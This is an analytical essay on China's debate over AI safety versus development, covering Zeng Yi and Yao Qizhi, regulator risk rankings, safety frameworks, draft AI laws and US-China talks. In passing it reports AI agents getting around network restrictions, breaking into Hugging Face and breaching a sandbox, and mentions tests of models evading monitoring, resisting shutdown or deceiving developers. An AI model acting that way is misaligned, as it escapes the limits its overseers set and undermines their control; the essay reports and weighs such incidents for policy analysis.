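Zeng and Yao also differ on what would make advanced AI safe. The IDAIS statements Yao has signed rely mostly on outside checks, such as evaluation, monitoring and verification. Zeng supports those checks but doubts they will be enough. Developers now teach models human values largely by having people rate their answers and training the models to produce the preferred ones. Zeng told China Daily's readers that this method would probably fail with a superintelligence, and that ideally the superintelligence would develop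 its own empathy, altruism and moral intuition.

At a Beijing forum on 25 July 2026, he gave a reason for distrusting piecemeal defences. His team had catalogued 176 patterns of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current large models, China News Service reported. He took this to mean that many risks had not yet appeared. The count is also consistent with models never developing most of these habits.

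Zeng's laboratory has tried to build the first pieces of a moral AI, including robots that recognise themselves in a mirror and simple models of empathy. In his slides, he connects this work to the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who taught that people have an innate knowledge of good and evil. Zeng hopes that AI will eventually be a partner to humanity, and thinks that human values will have to adapt too.

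This is far from a safety method. A mirror test reveals little about how a far more capable system would treat people, and a system that can deceive its makers could presumably imitate empathy too. Giving an AI a sense of self is also hard to reconcile with Zeng's advice to keep it as a tool. Zeng answers that inner morality and outside governance have to work together, so he at least isn't asking anyone to trust the machine's good character alone.

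Yao was much more optimistic in his latest public remarks, at the WAIC in July 2026. According to *圖靈獎得主上海論AI未來* (i-Media [愛傳媒], 2026), he predicted that AI would be completely different in five years and able to propose hypotheses, design experiments and draw conclusions. He said the important question was how people and AI could form the most efficient research team, not whether AI would replace people. The report does not mention him calling for a pause. He had signed the London declaration only three months before, so he had hardly stopped worrying. Still, an AI that does its own research is close to one that improves itself, which the Beijing signers had wanted to prohibit. Yao may see no conflict because he expects people to remain part of the research.

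### If only one country stops

Neither man has answered the slogan by name in any known text. Zeng came closest in his June 2023 essay, about two months after Zhou's post. He wrote that controlling the risks of AI was "not to hinder its development" but to keep that development steady and healthy, and that the signers of the pause letter had the same aim. This is close to Ding's later point about brakes, and it leaves open what to do when safety slows development. By 2026 his answer was to go slower, which contradicts the slogan in substance.

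The main objection is that a country that pauses lets its rivals take the lead. Hinton raised a version of this objection in May 2023, when he called the idea of stopping AI development too naive. Shen reported his remark on the same page as Zeng's interview. Hinton later signed the 2025 call for a prohibition.

Zeng and Yao can reply that they never asked China to stop alone. The 2023 letter addressed all laboratories, and the 2025 prohibition makes no exception for any country. Zeng proposed a global AI safety committee that would include every country. He accepts that one country might build the first superintelligence by itself, but says that making it safe for everyone would take global cooperation. The Venice signers suggested penalizing countries that cheat by making access to markets depend on compliance with the common standards.

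That answers the charge of disarming unilaterally, but a defender of the slogan can still ask what China should do until an agreement exists. The joint statements are little help here. Losing access to a market is a weak threat between the United States and China, which already restrict each other's technology. The Venice signers wrote that states would eventually have to go further. Under Zeng's principle that advanced countries bear more responsibility, most of the burden fell on the United States while China trailed, but China's share grows as the gap closes.

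The objection also assumes that rivals won't slow down, but some briefly did in the autumn of 2026. In *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗*, an article for the state-run Science and Technology Daily, Hu (胡, 2026) reported that OpenAI had suspended training of its newest models after an agent got around its network restrictions, and that Anthropic had suspended part of its training for several weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies to slow down together, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The pauses were short and voluntary, so they are weak evidence that a longer one would hold. Hu concluded that it seemed unwise either to ignore safety or to worry about it too much. The article presents the question as a debate among foreign companies and experts, and mentions neither Zeng nor Yao.

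## Where the two sides disagree and what Chinese policy shows

Chinese institutions are also having a version of this debate, mostly in technical standards and draft laws. These documents are better evidence than speeches because regulators and companies may have to apply them.

### Is losing control or falling behind the nearer danger?

On 24 November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published a report on AI safety. CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry that tests models and helps to write national standards, so its priorities matter in practice. According to issue 24 of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the report ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. It gives top priority to severe, likely risks that current systems already show. Data leaks from chatbots get medium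 priority because they are common but do limited damage. CAICT considers loss of control over AGI extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, so it gets "medium-low" priority.

This is the closest thing to official support for Zhou Hongyi's 2023 claim that it was too early to worry. But the ranking compares AI risks with one another, not with the danger of trailing the United States. Someone could accept the ranking and still think that losing control of AI would be worse than falling behind.

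A ranking based partly on near-term likelihood will also place a rare catastrophe low on the list until shortly before it becomes likely, which is too late if the defences take years to develop. CAICT partly allows for this by asking for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

CAICT's own testing focused on cyberattacks. It assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could have done real harm without changes. The models resisted only 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

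Judgements about what is unlikely can go out of date quickly. The same issue of the newsletter describes PACEbench, a test of hacking ability by Shanghai AI Lab and two other Chinese institutions. None of the seven frontier models tested could get past real defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat. About eight months later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) also covers a sandbox breach involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. These incidents make it harder to treat loss of control over AI as a distant or foreign problem, though they don't show that a permanent loss is imminent.

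In February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark that covers deception, loss of control and model self-awareness, as *AI Safety in China* #26 reported.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has moved in the same direction. The 2024 version mentioned AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control, but Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the framework treated this as an extreme case among the technology's indirect effects, alongside job losses and data centres' electricity use. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, discussed catastrophic risks in more depth. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The government issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according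 to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). This version warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", which probably means AI systems could speed up the development of their successors.

The frameworks guide the writing of later standards, and experts can discuss a danger in them at greater length without judging it to be near. TC260's experts could accept CAICT's ranking and leave version 3.0 unchanged.

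Concordia AI's tests are more worrying. In May 2026 it reported that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving, but their safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of its testing platform three weeks earlier, so some of the increase may come from changes in the tests. A model can also score much worse on such an index and still be very unlikely to escape human control, because the index isn't a probability.

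Better evidence would come from running the same tests on each new generation of models, in realistic conditions, to see how often they evade monitoring or resist shutdown. If the rate stayed flat while models became much more capable, CAICT's ranking would look sound. If it rose, Zeng and Yao would have a stronger case. The development-first side also needs to measure how much harm China suffers for each month it trails the United States. Its advocates have described this harm but don't seem to have estimated its size.

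### Do safety rules slow development?

China came close to testing this in 2023. In April the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI that required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call this requirement effectively impossible to meet. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, and companies lobbied quietly. Baidu had particular reason to lobby, since it had released its chatbot to invited users only a month before.

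The final Interim Measures, published in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. They called on developers to take effective steps to improve their training data, which is achievable, and exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state economic planning agency, signed them second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Signature order indicates rank in the Chinese bureaucracy, so the NDRC had evidently gained influence over AI policy.

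Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI governance, also used the slogan as the title of an analysis of the change. Singer and Sheehan translate it as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" and describe it as a phrase often used in Party circles. So its use in AI policy goes beyond technology executives, and here it accompanied a relaxation of the rules.

Both sides can cite what happened next. Companies registered 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model put China close to the frontier in early 2025. A defender of the slogan can credit this progress to regulators softening the April draft. But the final rules were still "highly burdensome", in Singer and Sheehan's words, and Chinese companies caught up while obeying them. Because the April draft never took effect, nobody knows how much it would have held back development.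 The rules were also largely about content, so they provide little evidence of how much a company would lose by, for example, delaying a model for three months to test whether it deceives its developers.

China has been much slower to pass a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Singer and Sheehan connect the later delay to the shift towards development. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing an official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Concordia AI judged that a clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law added no new legal requirements.

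Legal scholars have written their own drafts to fill the gap. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. Experts at Nanjing University produced a draft in April 2026, and a group at Zhejiang University followed in October.

The official language became more urgent over the same months. In March 2026 the justice minister promised to speed up research on a law. In July the NDRC's spokesman promised to speed up the legislative process itself, according to Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said the agency would accelerate work on a "foundational and comprehensive" AI law. Caixin noted in its report that China still had no national law dedicated to AI. A faster law would not necessarily be stricter, since Wang also wanted legislation to secure the supply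 of data, computing power and algorithms, alongside safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

To explain these swings, Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten control over technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. From 2017 to early 2020, China was trying to catch up, and it invested heavily in AI and regulated it very little. Then the economy recovered quickly from the first lockdowns, Chinese firms led the world in facial recognition, and the Party felt able to punish its own technology companies. It halted the stock market listing of Ant Group and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, while the CAC wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended this confidence. China's economy grew by only 3.1 per cent that year, and the United States had just restricted exports of advanced chips. Chinese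 regulators then issued the softer rules of 2023.

The account fits the record well, but it rests on only a few cycles. For most of the period, technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so it is hard to tell which drove policy. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that the two diverged in 2025, when Chinese models looked strong and the economy looked weak, and they make no firm prediction.

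Chinese AI policy seems to have tightened modestly so far in 2026. The government banned AI partners for minors and introduced new export controls on AI. In July, analysts told the South China Morning Post that regulation of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might soon change (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). By the end of October, Concordia AI was assuring its readers that the export controls did not mean the end of such models. The rules on AI companions still encourage the industry in principle. This modest tightening, much milder than the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, is roughly what one would expect from confident leaders with a weak economy.

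Chinese officials may instead be tightening the rules because AI systems have started to cause serious incidents. Sina Finance (新浪财经) reported that Wang Ruomeng mentioned this year's incidents at the same press conference and said that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone. If Chinese models fell well behind again while incidents continued, Singer and Sheehan's account would predict looser rules, and this explanation would not.

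Neither explanation shows whether the rules themselves slow companies down. To find out, researchers would need to know how much time and computing power developers spend on compliance, and how much of both they would have spent on testing anyway. Recent decisions by companies may provide a rougher test. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and Moonshot has curbed Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The second step of the argument behind the slogan will look stronger if these companies fall behind rivals that release everything at once, while Ding's comparison with brakes will look better if cautious customers prefer these companies' models.

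### How far do the advocates shape policy?

In July 2024, the Central Committee called for AI oversight, which AI safety advocates could count as a success. The call came from the Third Plenum, a meeting of senior officials that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. Some observers expected a government institute for frontier AI safety to follow, but months passed without clear signs of one.

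In February 2025 a network of Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA at the Paris AI summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, consider its creation a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China. Their title credits the scientists. On this reading, people who worried about catastrophic risks persuaded the state to support an organisation that works on those risks, while China's leaders were enthusiastic about DeepSeek. Singer and Sheehan find CnAISDA's claim to strong government backing credible.

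The other reading is that China needed an organisation to send to international meetings. Foreign scientists had been urging China to set up an institute, and without one it risked being left out while other countries agreed on how to test frontier models. CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, and its founders did not set it up to test models at home. It can therefore join international discussions of loss of control without delaying Chinese model releases.

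Both readings are probably partly right, since scientists and diplomats can want the same organisation for different reasons. But the diplomatic reading better explains why CnAISDA has no testing role, and later events also favour it. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that a new world body for AI would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for international cooperation. On 6 November 2026 the national legislature ratified the agreement to establish that body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. The advocates would have a stronger claim to have won if CnAISDA, or another body they support, gained the authority to examine a Chinese model before release and object to it.

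Technical expertise has also been a weakness in China's talks with the United States. At their meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent some of their best technical people to discuss AI safety. China's delegation came more from foreign affairs and had other priorities, and the talks stalled. An American critic quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) thought Beijing had used these early meetings mainly to gather information about the United States. The critic said that new talks could be judged serious or not by whether Chinese technical experts attended.

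The two countries launched a new AI dialogue in May 2026. Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown that September, in an essay that also described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. According to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman rebuked him on 14 September, the day Framework 3.0 came out. The ministry dismissed a slowdown as "fearmongering". Lim argues that Beijing accepts that the risks are real but wants an equal say in setting the standards. Amodei had given it an easy reason to refuse by casting China as the opponent.

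Chinese specialists outside government were less hostile. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, by Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, describes the specialists' reaction as scepticism rather than rejection, much like the reaction in the United States.

A few days before Xi visited Washington that month, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two governments notify each other about AI safety problems (The News International, *US-China AI talks*, 2026). The summit on 24 September produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that neither government agreed to slow anything down. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way.

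An incident channel is useful even to governments that intend to race, because it makes them less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. It is much less than Zeng and Yao have asked for. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. CnAISDA's lack of a role within China could therefore start to affect the country's cooperation with others.

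Inside China, the advocates have been more successful at getting a hearing than at securing binding commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies (Singer and Sheehan count 16) made voluntary safety commitments similar to those that international companies had made in Seoul that May. Almost two years later, in October 2026, ByteDance's research team Seed announced a department for alignment and preparedness. Press reports called it the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). If those reports are right, the commitments had not led any other leading Chinese laboratory to create such a department.

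Zeng has a more direct route to the regulator. The CAC organises the World Internet Conference, where in November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University presented a report with contributions from about 40 experts. They proposed international emergency procedures that would include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. By September 2026, however, Concordia AI was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Zeng's advice may have helped, but after a summer of incidents, the regulator could have reached the same view without him. It is also hard to tell whether Zheng Nanning's unpublished briefing to the Politburo influenced policy.

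The AI law would be a clearer test of the advocates' influence. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led its model law, has called for a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a high-risk AI technology. He cites leading scientists' warnings about superintelligence, rejects developing first and regulating later, and wants strict conditions on the power so that officials can't abuse it. He also admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. If the official draft includes his safety valve, with conditions that a real model could meet, the advocates will have changed what the state can do. If the law only repeats the need to balance development and security, they will have gained little since the Third Plenum.
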